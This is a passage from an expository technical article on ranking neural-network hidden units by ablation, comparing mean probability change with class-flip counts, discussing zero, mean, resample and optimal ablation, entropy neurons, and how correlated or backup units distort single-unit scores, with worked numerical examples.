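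If the mean change is 0.02 and $d = 0.3$, at most 6.7 percent of the set can start with a probability of 0.2 or less, or 0.8 or more, and flip. The share reaches this limit only if every flipped example starts exactly 0.3 from the boundary and barely crosses it, and no other example's probability changes. Real figures should be well below the limit.

Flips on uncertain examples have no such limit. A move from 0.501 to 0.499 flips the class but changes the probability by only 0.002. In a validation set of only such examples, a unit could flip every prediction with a mean change of 0.002. Adding the share of examples closer to 0.5 than $d$ to the earlier limit bounds the total share of flips, and the baseline pass already gives that share of examples. If 4 percent of the examples have a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, a unit with a mean change of 0.02 can flip at most 10.7 percent of the set.

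A probability can also fall from nearly 1 to just above 0.5 without flipping the class, so a unit could have a mean change of almost 0.5 and a flip count of zero.

With several classes, the gap between the two highest probabilities replaces the distance from 0.5. If the gap is $g$, a flip requires the probabilities of the leading class and the class that overtakes it to change by a combined total of at least $g$, so the total variation distance is at least $g/2$. Flips on examples with a gap of $g$ or more can therefore make up at most a fraction $2D(u)/g$ of the set.

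### Flips and accuracy

With two classes, every flip turns either a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. The flip count is the sum of the two kinds, while the change in accuracy depends on the difference between them. If ablating a unit flips 30 of 1,000 predictions, 16 from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points although 3 percent of the predictions have changed. With more than two classes, a flip can also replace one wrong answer with another, which adds to the flip count without changing accuracy.

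Such near-cancellation is common in compressed language models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models with versions whose numbers were rounded to save memory. Across six rounding schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by 0 to 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped between right and wrong. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the flip counts on multiple-choice tests by roughly another 20 to 40 percent.

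Many wrong answers become right, even though there are usually fewer wrong answers to begin with and each question has only one right option. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the model's two highest probabilities, which tends to be smaller when the answer is wrong. On a test with four options per question, Llama2-70b's margin averaged 0.758 for correct answers and 0.434 for incorrect ones. Rounding the model to four bits changed 5.0 percent of its correct answers and 13.2 percent of its incorrect ones. A wrong answer that changes also has roughly at least a one-in-three chance of becoming the right one.

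If removing a hidden unit disturbs the logits haphazardly, its flips should be fairly balanced. A lopsided split, such as 28 from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, is better evidence that the unit helps the classifier than a large total is. When labels exist, the two counts are worth printing separately.

Flips can matter even when accuracy holds steady. Dutta and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the compressed models on open-ended dialogue, and models with many flips did worse. Their results also give a reason not to compare flip counts across datasets. One four-bit scheme flipped 8 to 16 percent of answers on the difficult four-option test but 3 to 6 percent on an easier one. Flip counts depend on how many examples lie near the decision boundary as well as how much the model has changed.

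On the four-option test, flips and KL divergence ranked the compressed models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.981. But those models were compressed by rounding, and *Sirius-Tiamat* found weaker agreement when compression deleted parts of a model.

### Four combinations of scores

A simple way to use both scores is to plot each unit's mean absolute probability change against its flip rate. "High" and "low" are then relative to the other units in that network.

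| | Many flips | Few flips |
|---|---|---|
| High mean change | The unit's support often exceeds the margin, so many decisions depend on it | The unit mostly changes confidence: it opposes decisions, or supports ones with margin to spare |
| Low mean change | The unit tips examples that were already close to the boundary | Removing the unit alone does little on this data |

Ablating a neuron in a Sudoku-playing network can have a large effect on both scores. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes neurons tied to single cells of the board, which commit the network to filling a cell once only one digit fits there. The researchers took 1,000 boards with two such cells and substituted an average value for the activation of the neuron or neurons tied to the cell the network was about to fill. The probability of the correct digit fell by 0.59. Since the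 network had divided its probability about evenly between the two cells, almost none can have remained on that digit, and the top prediction must have changed on most boards. Both scores would be lower over all boards, because these were boards on which the neuron's cell was ready to be filled.

When a unit has a low mean change but many flips, as B does, the next step is to check the margins of the flipped examples. If the margins are all tiny, almost any disturbance might have flipped the same examples, and the count may be partly chance. If the examples also have something in common, such as a class that the network often confuses with another, the unit may be what separates those two classes.

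A low score on both measures doesn't show that a unit is useless. Another unit may compensate for its removal, or the validation set may contain few of the examples on which it matters.

### Neurons that change confidence

Entropy neurons in language models are the clearest known cases of a large change with few flips. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) took neurons in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B, one at a time, and replaced their activations with their averages over 4,000 tokens of text. For each neuron, they recorded how much the entropy changed and how often the top prediction did. Replacing the activations of one group of neurons had a large effect on entropy but hardly ever changed the top prediction.

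Entropy neurons act through a normalization step just before the output. That step divides the model's final hidden state, a long list of numbers, by a measure of its overall size, and a matrix then converts the result into logits. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix maps about a dozen of the 768 directions in which the hidden state can vary to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions, so an active one adds almost nothing to any logit directly. But it makes the hidden state larger, so the normalization step divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink by about the same factor.

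Shrinking all logits by the same factor flattens the probabilities but keeps their order. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and halving the logits gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.20. If ablating a unit caused this change on every example, the unit would rank high on many lists of average change, but its class-flip count would be zero because the top class stays the same.

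To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons while holding the divisor in the normalization step fixed. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, fixing the divisor did not significantly change ablation's effect on the loss. For six entropy neurons the effect shrank, in some cases to a small fraction of what it had been. Normalization accounted for about 80 percent of the effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but about 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma.

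Later work supports the mechanism. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the same neurons in GPT-2 Medium lost their effect after the researchers made the normalization step linear. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, so these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence.

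Entropy neurons also affect some of a model's decisions. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined prompts whose text contradicts what a model learned in training. Ablating entropy neurons shifted which of the two sources the model relied on, and the effect was larger than that of nearly all the control ablations. A flip count from ordinary text can miss this effect because few of its examples contain such a contradiction.

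Pruning a network by flip count alone would probably remove entropy neurons early. In GPT-2 Small, the strongest entropy neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong. Without it, the model would make nearly the same predictions but be more overconfident in its mistakes.

A binary classifier with no normalization before its output doesn't have this mechanism, because each unit in the last hidden layer just adds to the logit. Such a classifier can still contain units like A, which push the logit toward the predicted class when the margin is large and away from it when the margin is small.

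### Looking for flips directly

Researchers have used flips both to test rankings and to find components. *Is Attention Interpretable?* compared the effect of removing the largest attention weight with that of removing a random one. In 84 to 90 percent of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal flipped the decision, so flips could not be used to distinguish the two weights in those documents.

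The researchers therefore also removed weights cumulatively from the top of a ranking until the decision flipped. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. Ranking weights by the gradient of the output often flipped the decision sooner than ranking them by size. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) applied the same test to modified networks and found that their decisions flipped after far fewer removals than the standard version's. The test works equally well for a list of hidden units, although it measures the effect of removing them together.

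More recent work looks for the components that control a particular decision. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) examines whether AI agents ask their user a question or act without asking. The researchers shifted a layer's activations along a chosen direction, which changes many units at once, and counted how often needless questions turned into actions. In a Qwen model, the shift flipped 23 percent of cases at layer 24 and none at layers 12 and 20. In Phi-4, it flipped all cases at every layer from 22 to 34.

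Flips also show which prediction replaces the old one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron that responds when a text refers to state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0, which is zero ablation, to 2. In most examples they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. A mean absolute change wouldn't show which answer gained probability, so with several classes it helps to list the most common pairs of old and new predictions for each unit.

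Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, search for single neurons whose ablation flips whether a model's answer is correct. They define a neuron as one number in a layer's output, and ablate it by replacing it with an average instead of zero. To save time, they first ablate a large group of neurons together. If the group's flip rate is confidently below 20 percent, they discard the group. Otherwise, they split it in half and continue. They treat flips from right to wrong and flips from wrong to right separately.

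On arithmetic problems with numbers up to 299, Qwen2-7B answered 71.8 percent correctly, and the search found 135 influential neurons. When these neurons were ablated one at a time, every correct answer became wrong under at least one ablation, and 72.8 percent of the wrong answers became right under at least one. The 72.8 percent includes every wrong answer that any of the 135 ablations corrected, so it does not measure the effect of any single ablation.

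Sovrano and colleagues compared the search with ablating every candidate neuron one at a time. For flips from right to wrong in Qwen2-7B, the search used about 2 percent as many ablations and found 120 of 160 influential neurons, including all 48 with a flip rate of at least 50 percent. For flips from wrong to right, it found only 11 of 168. When the search removes hundreds of neurons together, it can miss one whose removal corrects an answer, so it is much better at finding neurons that decisions depend on than neurons that cause errors.

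### The choice of threshold

The main objection to flip counts is that they depend on the probability threshold for predicting the positive class. In the three-unit example, A has no flips at a threshold of 0.5, and B and C have two each. At a threshold of 0.7, A has two flips and the others have none. Changing the threshold does not affect the network's probabilities, so the mean absolute probability change stays the same.

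But a deployed system usually has a threshold too. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, distinguish a model's prediction from the decision based on it. A lender may accept an applicant with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough. They show that an input may change the prediction a lot without changing the decision, or change the decision while having little effect on the prediction. Their examples concern inputs, but the same reasoning applies to hidden units. It therefore makes sense to count flips at the threshold the system uses. For a threshold $t$, the flip condition still holds if one first subtracts $\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$ from the logit.

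The mean absolute probability change, $D(u)$, is useful when nobody knows the threshold, because it equals the unit's flip rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight. A probability that moves from $p$ to $q$ crosses every threshold between them, which is a share $|p - q|$ of all thresholds. B's flip rate is 50 percent at a threshold of 0.5 but averages 9.2 percent over all thresholds. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, 2011) gives a related interpretation of prediction errors, in which a fixed threshold corresponds to counting mistakes and a uniform spread of thresholds corresponds to absolute error.

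One can also average the flip rate over part of the threshold range. If the threshold will lie between 0.6 and 0.8, one raises any probability below 0.6 to 0.6, lowers any above 0.8 to 0.8, and divides the resulting mean absolute change by 0.2, the width of the range. In the three-unit example, the average flip rate is then 44 percent for A, 13 percent for C and 3 percent for B.

Flip counts also ignore how much the probability changes. With two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 isn't counted, while a fall from 0.501 to 0.499 counts as much as one from 0.99 to 0.01. *Is Attention Interpretable?* adds that flips are probably too coarse for tasks with very many possible outputs, such as translation, where almost any change might alter the top choice.

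How much a class flip matters depends on how the output is used. If a program acts only on the predicted class, a fall in that class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't change what the program does, although another small drop could. If a lender uses the probability to set an interest rate, the same fall changes what the customer pays, but a flip count would miss it.

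## What does setting a unit to zero measure?

Both scores compare the intact network with the same network when one unit outputs 0 on every example. They therefore depend on how far the unit's activation usually is from 0 and how much it varies between examples. Only the variation can carry information about the input, so a high score alone doesn't show that a unit carries any.

### The constant part and the varying part

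Let $h_i$ be a unit's activation on example $i$, $\bar h$ its average over the validation set, and $w$ its outgoing weight. If the unit feeds the output directly, its contribution has two parts:

$$w h_i = w\bar h + w(h_i - \bar h)$$

The constant part, $w\bar h$, acts as an extra bias. The varying part averages to zero over the set. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation, which replaces the activation with $\bar h$, removes only the varying part.

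An extreme case is a unit that always adds 2 to the logit, in a network whose output bias of −2 cancels it. For an example with a logit of 1, zeroing the unit lowers the logit to −1 and the probability from 0.731 to 0.269, which flips the prediction. The same happens for every example with a logit between 0 and 2. If many examples lie in that range, the unit could rank first on both lists. But its activation never changes, so it carries no information about the input. A developer could delete it and raise the bias from −2 to 0 without changing the network's output on any input. Under mean ablation, the unit scores 0 on both measures.

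Few units are constant, but most have some constant part, and its size can depend on how the network is written. Suppose that unit B, a tanh unit in the three-unit example, has an outgoing weight of 1. Since $\tanh(s) = 2\sigma(2s) - 1$, one can replace B with a sigmoid unit by doubling its incoming weights and bias, setting its outgoing weight to 2 and adding −1 to the output bias. The network's output stays the same on every input, but B's contributions on the four examples change from 0, 0, 0.75 and −0.75 to 1, 1, 1.75 and 0.25. Zeroing the new B gives a mean absolute probability change of 0.169 instead of 0.092, and one class flip instead of two.

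Mean ablation gives 0.092 and two flips for both versions, because the rewriting shifts B's average contribution by the same amount as each individual contribution. In the original three-unit example, each unit's contributions average to zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation give the same scores.

### When zero is a normal value

A ReLU unit outputs 0 whenever its input sum is negative, which for many units is most of the time. On those examples, zero ablation changes nothing. On the others, it gives the unit a value that the later layers often received during training, but that value still carries information. If a unit is active only for images that contain wheels, a 0 means "no wheels" rather than "unknown". A ReLU unit that is active on every example never outputs 0 on that data, so it is more like the unit that always adds 2. The baseline pass shows how often each unit outputs 0.

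A tanh unit can output 0, the middle of its range, but a saturated one is nearly always close to −1 or 1. A sigmoid unit never outputs 0, because its output lies strictly between 0 and 1. Its average activation is therefore positive, so it always has a constant part.

Some units have no activation function to fix their range. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) examines individual values inside attention heads, just before the output weights. Most of these values had distributions centered near zero that were roughly bell-shaped or more sharply peaked. A minority did not, including one with two peaks, both away from zero.

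Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to calculate how far from neutral a replacement value is. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$, then replacing $a$ with the value $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

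A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it no longer separates the two statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement. Zero ablation has a dose of $2m/(a' - a)$, which is 0 only if the midpoint $m$ is 0. Ahmad and colleagues point out that this dose depends on the data and differs from prompt to prompt, as does the dose of mean ablation.

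A neuron might have an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zeroing it is a dose of −2 for the true statement and 2 for the false one. The activation on the true statement drops below 1, the value for the false statement, and the activation on the false statement moves further from "true". Zeroing this neuron therefore sets its signal to an exaggerated "false" on both statements rather than removing it.

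### Other values to put in its place

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests how specific the circuits found in language models are. It uses zero ablation for its main experiments but calls zero an arbitrary value for the model. Researchers have tried several other replacement values. Resample ablation uses the unit's activation on a different example, chosen at random. Optimal ablation uses the constant that harms the model's output least. Peak ablation, proposed by Pochinkov and colleagues, uses the unit's most common value.

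For a unit that feeds the output directly, we can compare these methods by the average squared change they make to the logit. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the unit's activation.

| Method | Replacement value | Average squared change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | $w^2(s^2 + \bar h^2)$ |
| Mean ablation | $\bar h$ | $w^2 s^2$ |
| Resample ablation | The activation on a random example | $2w^2 s^2$ |
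| Optimal or peak ablation | A chosen constant $a$ | $w^2(s^2 + (\bar h - a)^2)$ |

Zero and mean ablation give nearly the same result when $\bar h$ is small compared with $s$. They can rank units very differently when some units have a large average and others don't. Resampling doubles the squared change of mean ablation for every unit, because the replacement value also varies, so both methods rank units the same way by squared change. These formulas describe the logit. The change in probability also depends on how close each example is to the decision boundary, so the formulas are only a guide to $D(u)$.

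### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that ablation should measure how well the model could have done without a component. Replacing the component's activation can make the output worse through deletion or spoofing, and in their view only deletion is relevant to that measurement. Deletion is the loss of information that the original activation carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information. The new value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the rest of the network in a way that never occurred in training, so that later activations stop making sense.

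They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs and relies on one component to distinguish them. The intact model gives the correct class a probability of 1. If the component's information were missing (deletion), a sensible model would give each class 0.5. If the component instead takes its value from the other input (spoofing), the model gives the wrong class a probability of 1. The KL divergence from the original output is about 0.69 for deletion and infinite for spoofing.

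Spoofing inflates mean absolute probability change much less than it inflates the KL divergence. In the same example, deletion changes the probability by 0.5 on both inputs. Resampling changes it by 1 when the draw picks the other input and by 0 when it picks the same one, which also averages 0.5. So findings about how much spoofing inflates the KL divergence don't apply directly to $D(u)$.

The unit that always adds 2 carries no information to delete, so the whole 0.46 change in probability comes from inserting a value the unit never has.

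Optimal ablation is meant to keep spoofing to a minimum. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss, measured against the intact model's output, when the component has the constant value $a$ on every input. The optimal constant $a^*$ is the one that makes $g$ smallest. Li and Janson prove that no other method of removing all of the component's information gives a smaller loss gap. Any such method has to choose its replacement value $A$ without regard to the input, since otherwise the value could reveal something about the input. The method's average loss is then an average of $g$ over the values it chooses, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

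$$\mathbb{E}_A\,[g(A)] \ge g(a^*)$$

The result applies to zero and mean ablation, which each use one constant, and to resample ablation, which draws from many. The optimal constant carries no information about the input either, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above $g(a^*)$ to spoofing.

They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. If a unit feeds a single sigmoid output directly and the loss is KL divergence, the optimal constant is the one that makes the average probability the same before and after ablation, so it is easier to find it by trying values on the stored logits. The constant is optimal only for the loss that defines it, so it needn't give the smallest $D(u)$ or the fewest class flips.

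Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation also has limits. If every value a component can take is strong evidence for some particular input, no constant is neutral. The best constant may also let the model reach the answer by a route it doesn't normally use, and then the small loss gap understates how much the intact model depends on the component.

### How much the choice matters

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using the same kind of task as Zhang and Nanda, in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. They ablated the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (the layers of hidden units between the attention layers) one at a time. Their reference method was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its value on the same sentence with different names. Because most of the sentence stays the same, the new value is less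 likely to conflict with the rest of the network.

| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap, median component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |

If one accepts the paper's definition of spoofing, it accounts for nearly nine tenths of what zero ablation measures for the median component. The rank correlations matter more to someone who only wants a sorted list, and most of their improvement comes from replacing zero with the mean, while optimizing the constant adds less.

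Li and Janson judge counterfactual ablation to be the best of the older methods, but its ranking is not known to be the true one. They have some independent evidence from the circuit that earlier researchers worked out by hand for this task. When they replaced everything outside a circuit with optimal constants, an automatic search found a circuit of the same size with a loss only 29 percent lower than that of the hand-made one. With the other methods, including counterfactual ablation, the search found smaller circuits with losses 84 to 85 percent lower. If the hand-made circuit does contain the important parts, the other methods must be adding considerable damage unrelated to what was removed.

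It is also unclear how far the 11.1 percent applies to hidden units. The optimization can adjust many values for a head or an MLP block, which outputs a long list of numbers at every word, but only one for a single unit in an ordinary classifier.

Later studies found closer agreement between zero and mean ablation. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested seven language models on 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they found the 1 percent of units whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, ablated those units together, and measured how much less often the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In five models, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 across the phenomena. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT2-XL.

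The average activations explain most of this pattern. In the five models with high correlations, they were tiny, around 0.0001 or less, so replacing a unit's activation with its mean was almost the same as setting it to zero. In GPT2-XL, the averages were often clearly different from zero. Kryvosheieva and colleagues don't give a figure for Gemma.

There are two reasons not to give the high correlations much weight. They compare the effects of removing whole groups of units, not the ranks of single units. The description of the method also suggests that units were replaced with one average over all units, not each unit's own average. That would also explain why ablating a random 1 percent of units, the control group, lowered accuracy by 1.68 points with zeros but 5.82 points with means, since using a unit's own average should usually do less damage than using zero. For the selected units,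 the drops were similar, at 7.61 points with zeros and 7.88 with means, so with means, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by only about 2 points more than ablating random ones.

*Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their effect on recalling facts. The first-layer MLP block ranked first under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in activations from a matched prompt, though mean ablation had smaller effects than zero ablation. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that removing the components identified as driving a prediction gave results that agreed to within seven percentage points under zero, mean and resample ablation. But when only those components were kept and everything else was replaced, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. Zeroing everything else also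 removes the components that work against the prediction, so the predicted answer's score can be higher than in the intact model.

The choice can still decide the result for a single component. A hobbyist's forum post from May 2026 describes a search for the attention head that drives a feature in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The feature, a pattern of activation that a separate network extracted from the layer, responds to repeated words. Zeroing one head reduced the feature's activation by 57 percent, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7 percent. So the feature depended on the head's constant output, and the head's response to the particular text did not help to drive it. For a different feature and another head, both methods gave a drop of about 30 percent. These results come from one layer of one model, and the hobbyist did not try resample ablation.

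### Problems with the mean

Mean ablation can change the output on examples where the unit contributes nothing. Suppose a ReLU unit adds 4 to the logit on 10 percent of examples and 0 on the rest, and that the intact logit is −0.2 on every example. Zeroing the unit lowers the logit to −4.2 on the examples where it is active and changes nothing elsewhere, so $D(u)$ is 0.044 and no prediction flips. Mean ablation sets the unit's contribution to its average, 0.4, on every example. This raises the logit to 0.2 on the 90 percent of examples where the unit was inactive, and all of those predictions flip. $D(u)$ is 0.133, three times as high as with zeroing. The optimal constant for KL divergence would have the unit contribute about 0.19, roughly halfway between zero and the mean.

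This is an extreme case, because all the examples lie very near the decision boundary. But many ReLU units output zero on most inputs, and their mean activation may be a value they never take. The same is true of a unit whose activation distribution has two peaks. For example, a tanh unit that is always near −1 or 1 may have a mean close to 0. Pochinkov and colleagues proposed peak ablation partly because of such units.

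The mean also depends on the data. The earlier neuron, with an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, has a mean of 2 in a balanced set, which is neutral. If 90 percent of the statements are true, its mean is 2.8. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, mean ablation is then a dose of 0.8 on true statements, which leaves most of the signal in place, and −0.8 on false ones, which nearly reverses it. The activation changes by 0.36 on average, compared with 1 in the balanced set, so the neuron's score falls even though the neuron is the same. If labels are available, averaging the two class means avoids this, because the result is 2 whatever the mix.

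A more general problem is that later layers respond nonlinearly to activations. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the output is a linear function of the activation and the loss is squared error. Otherwise, it can be arbitrarily bad. For example, if a regression model's predictions are too high whenever a component is at its mean, mean ablation will make the component look useful on data where the model already predicts too high and harmful where it predicts too low.

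Resample ablation always uses a value that the unit actually takes, so it avoids unnatural mean values. But it can insert false information about the input, and it needs several random draws per example to give a stable score.

### The off-distribution objection

Critics of zero ablation often object that it takes the network off-distribution, into a state it never encountered in training. The network may behave erratically there, so a large change in the output could be due more to the unfamiliar state than to the loss of the unit's contribution. Pochinkov and colleagues similarly describe the damage from ablation as the loss of the unit's information plus noise that grows as the replacement moves away from the unit's usual value.

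The objection is weaker for a unit that feeds the output directly. No later layer processes the unusual value, so zeroing the unit shifts the logit by exactly the unit's contribution. The score can still be misleading because zeroing also removes the constant part of that contribution, but the effect is predictable.

For earlier units, Li and Janson reply that nearly every intervention is off-distribution. One can usually calculate a neuron's activation almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing it alone creates a combination that training almost never produced. This is true whether the replacement is zero, the mean or a resampled value. With input features such as pixels, researchers sometimes draw a replacement that fits the surrounding pixels. Inside a network, a replacement that fits the other neurons would be almost the same as the original activation, so ablation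 would measure almost no effect.

Li and Janson therefore think checking for spoofing is a better test than checking whether a state is off-distribution. An ordinary value from a different input can do a lot of harm, while an unusual value does none if the later layers treat it as they would the original.

Training with dropout is another answer to the objection, because the later layers learn to work with zeros and zero becomes close to a neutral value. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also spreads the same work over many units, which makes the scores less useful even as they become more accurate. Retraining a network with dropout just to measure it doesn't help much either, since the result is a different network.

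### Why people still use zero

Zero ablation needs no reference data, no optimized constant and no random draws. Anyone who zeroes the same unit in the same network makes the same intervention, whereas replacing the unit's activation with its mean can give different results if people average over different datasets.

The effects of zeroing can be hard to interpret, though. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied attention heads that appear when developers train language models to reason, and tested groups of heads by setting their outputs to zero. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing a handful of heads identified on trivia questions reduced the scores on all four math and science tests to 0. In a 7-billion-parameter model, doing the same raised two of the four scores. The drop in the smaller model could mean that the heads were essential or that the zeros themselves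 disrupted the model, and zero ablation alone can't show which.

The best argument for setting a unit to zero is that it has the same effect as pruning. Pruning deletes the unit and its weights, so the next layer receives nothing from it, which is the same as receiving 0. If a developer plans to delete units without changing anything else, zero ablation measures exactly the effect of deleting one. The score should then include the constant part, because the network will lose that too.

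Pochinkov and colleagues removed random attention neurons from four models and found little difference between setting them to zero and setting them to their mean. With half of these neurons removed, the accuracy of Mistral 7B fell from 60.1 percent to 48.0 with zeros, 49.7 with means and 51.3 with peak values. In an image model, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. Resampling was usually much worse, at 18 to 27 percent for Mistral, but the researchers took the new values from random or generated text, or random pixels, rather than from other examples in the dataset.

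A developer who prunes a unit can also keep its constant part, without enlarging the network, by adding $w\bar h$ to the bias of each unit it feeds. Mean ablation then measures the effect of the deletion exactly. Some pruning methods do something similar during training by shrinking a component's varying output to zero and leaving a learned constant. With this correction, the unit that always adds 2 can be deleted without changing the output, although zero ablation may have ranked it first.

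For units that feed the output directly, the activations stored in the baseline pass are enough to compute each score under both zero and mean ablation. A unit that ranks much higher under zero ablation probably does so because of its constant part, $w\bar h$. Printing this value beside the scores makes such units easy to spot.

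## What happens to the ranking when units are correlated?

Both scores measure the effect of removing one unit while keeping all the others. If another unit's activation is correlated with the removed unit's, the result depends on how their combined effect on the output is split between them. Two units can each score low even though the network fails when both are removed. A unit can also score high when the two together have little effect.

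### Shared work

Suppose a sigmoid output has no bias and only two inputs, the hidden units P and Q. The two units always have the same activation, which is 1 on half of the validation set and −1 on the other half. If both outgoing weights are 2, the logit is 4 or −4, and the predicted class has a probability of 0.982.

Zeroing either P or Q leaves a logit of 2 or −2. The probability of the predicted class falls by 0.101 to 0.881, and no prediction flips. Zeroing both leaves a logit of 0 on every example, so the network gives every example the same output, and the probability changes by 0.482. In a larger network, a unit with a score of 0.15 would outrank both P and Q, although removing the pair changes the probability about three times as much as removing that unit.

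The two single scores add up to less than the joint one because the sigmoid is nearly flat at a logit of 4. Losing the first 2 points of logit lowers the probability by 0.101, and losing the next 2 lowers it by 0.381. If P and Q had the same weights but varied independently, they would cancel on half of the examples and leave the logit at 0, where the probability is most sensitive to changes in the logit. Each would then score 0.241, so the correlation alone cuts their scores by more than half.

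The problem gets worse with more copies. If ten identical units each have a weight of 0.4, the network's output is the same as before, but removing one unit changes the probability by only 0.009. Removing two changes it by 0.021, so testing pairs would hardly reveal the problem either.

### Opposed work

If P instead has a weight of 10 and Q a weight of −8, the logit is 2 or −2, and the predicted class has a probability of 0.881. Zeroing P leaves only Q's contribution, so the probability changes by 0.880 and every prediction flips. Zeroing Q changes the probability by 0.119 and flips no predictions. Zeroing both changes it by 0.381, less than half as much as zeroing P alone. P would probably rank first on both lists, mostly because zeroing it leaves nothing to offset Q's contribution.

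### Same function, different ranking

Since P and Q always have the same activation, only the sum of their weights affects the output. Every row below is therefore the same function, with a total weight of 4:

| Weight of P | Weight of Q | Change without P | Change without Q | Change without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.482 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.251 | 0.029 | 0.482 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.029 | 0.251 | 0.482 |
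| 4 | 0 | 0.482 | 0 | 0.482 |
| 12 | −8 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.482 |

One can rank either unit ahead of the other, or give P almost any score, without changing the intact network's predictions or the joint score.

Without weight decay, training does little to favor one row over another. The slope of the loss is the same for both outgoing weights, so plain gradient descent changes them by equal amounts, and the difference between them keeps its random initial value as long as the activations stay identical. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, favors an even split. For a total of 2, weights of 1 and 1 have a sum of squares of 2, while 10 and −8 have 164. An even split is therefore expected in a network trained with weight decay, and an opposed pair as extreme as 10 and −8 is unlikely.

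Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn against assuming that a neuron is responsible for a clearly defined part of a network's behavior. This assumption fails for identical units, because the network's behavior doesn't determine how much each one contributes.

### Backups with no effect of their own

A unit can also have a single score of exactly zero even though the network would need it if another unit failed. For example, P and Q could instead be in an earlier layer, each with an activation of 1 on positive examples and 0 on an equal number of negative ones. The later layers add the two activations, cap the sum at 1 (which two ReLU units can do), multiply it by 8 and subtract 4, so the logit is again 4 or −4.

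Ablating either P or Q alone changes nothing, because the other unit still brings the sum to 1. If both are ablated, the logit is −4 on every example, all the positive examples flip, and the mean absolute probability change is 0.482.

In this network, both units are active before either is ablated, but a backup can also be dormant until the main unit fails. Suppose Q computes $\text{ReLU}(R - P)$, where R is a third unit that, like P, is 1 on positive examples and 0 on negative ones. In the intact network, Q is 0 on every example. Ablating P raises Q to 1 on the positive examples, so Q can take over. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activations, derivatives and single-ablation effect. No score that uses only these measurements on the intact network can distinguish them.

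### A pair that matters only together

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, describe the reverse situation. Two units are each either on or off, and the class is positive when exactly one is on. Neither unit alone carries any information about the class, but together they determine it.

Ablation does detect such a pair. Let P and Q be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the later layers return a logit of 4 when exactly one is 1 and −4 otherwise. Zeroing P flips the two combinations in which P was 1, so half of the predictions change and the mean absolute probability change is 0.482. Zeroing Q gives the same score, as does zeroing both, which flips only the two combinations with a logit of 4. A ranking by each unit's information about the class would put both units last, but ablation gives each of them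 the full effect of the pair. P and Q are also uncorrelated, so a correlation matrix wouldn't reveal the link between them.

### Combinations the network never met
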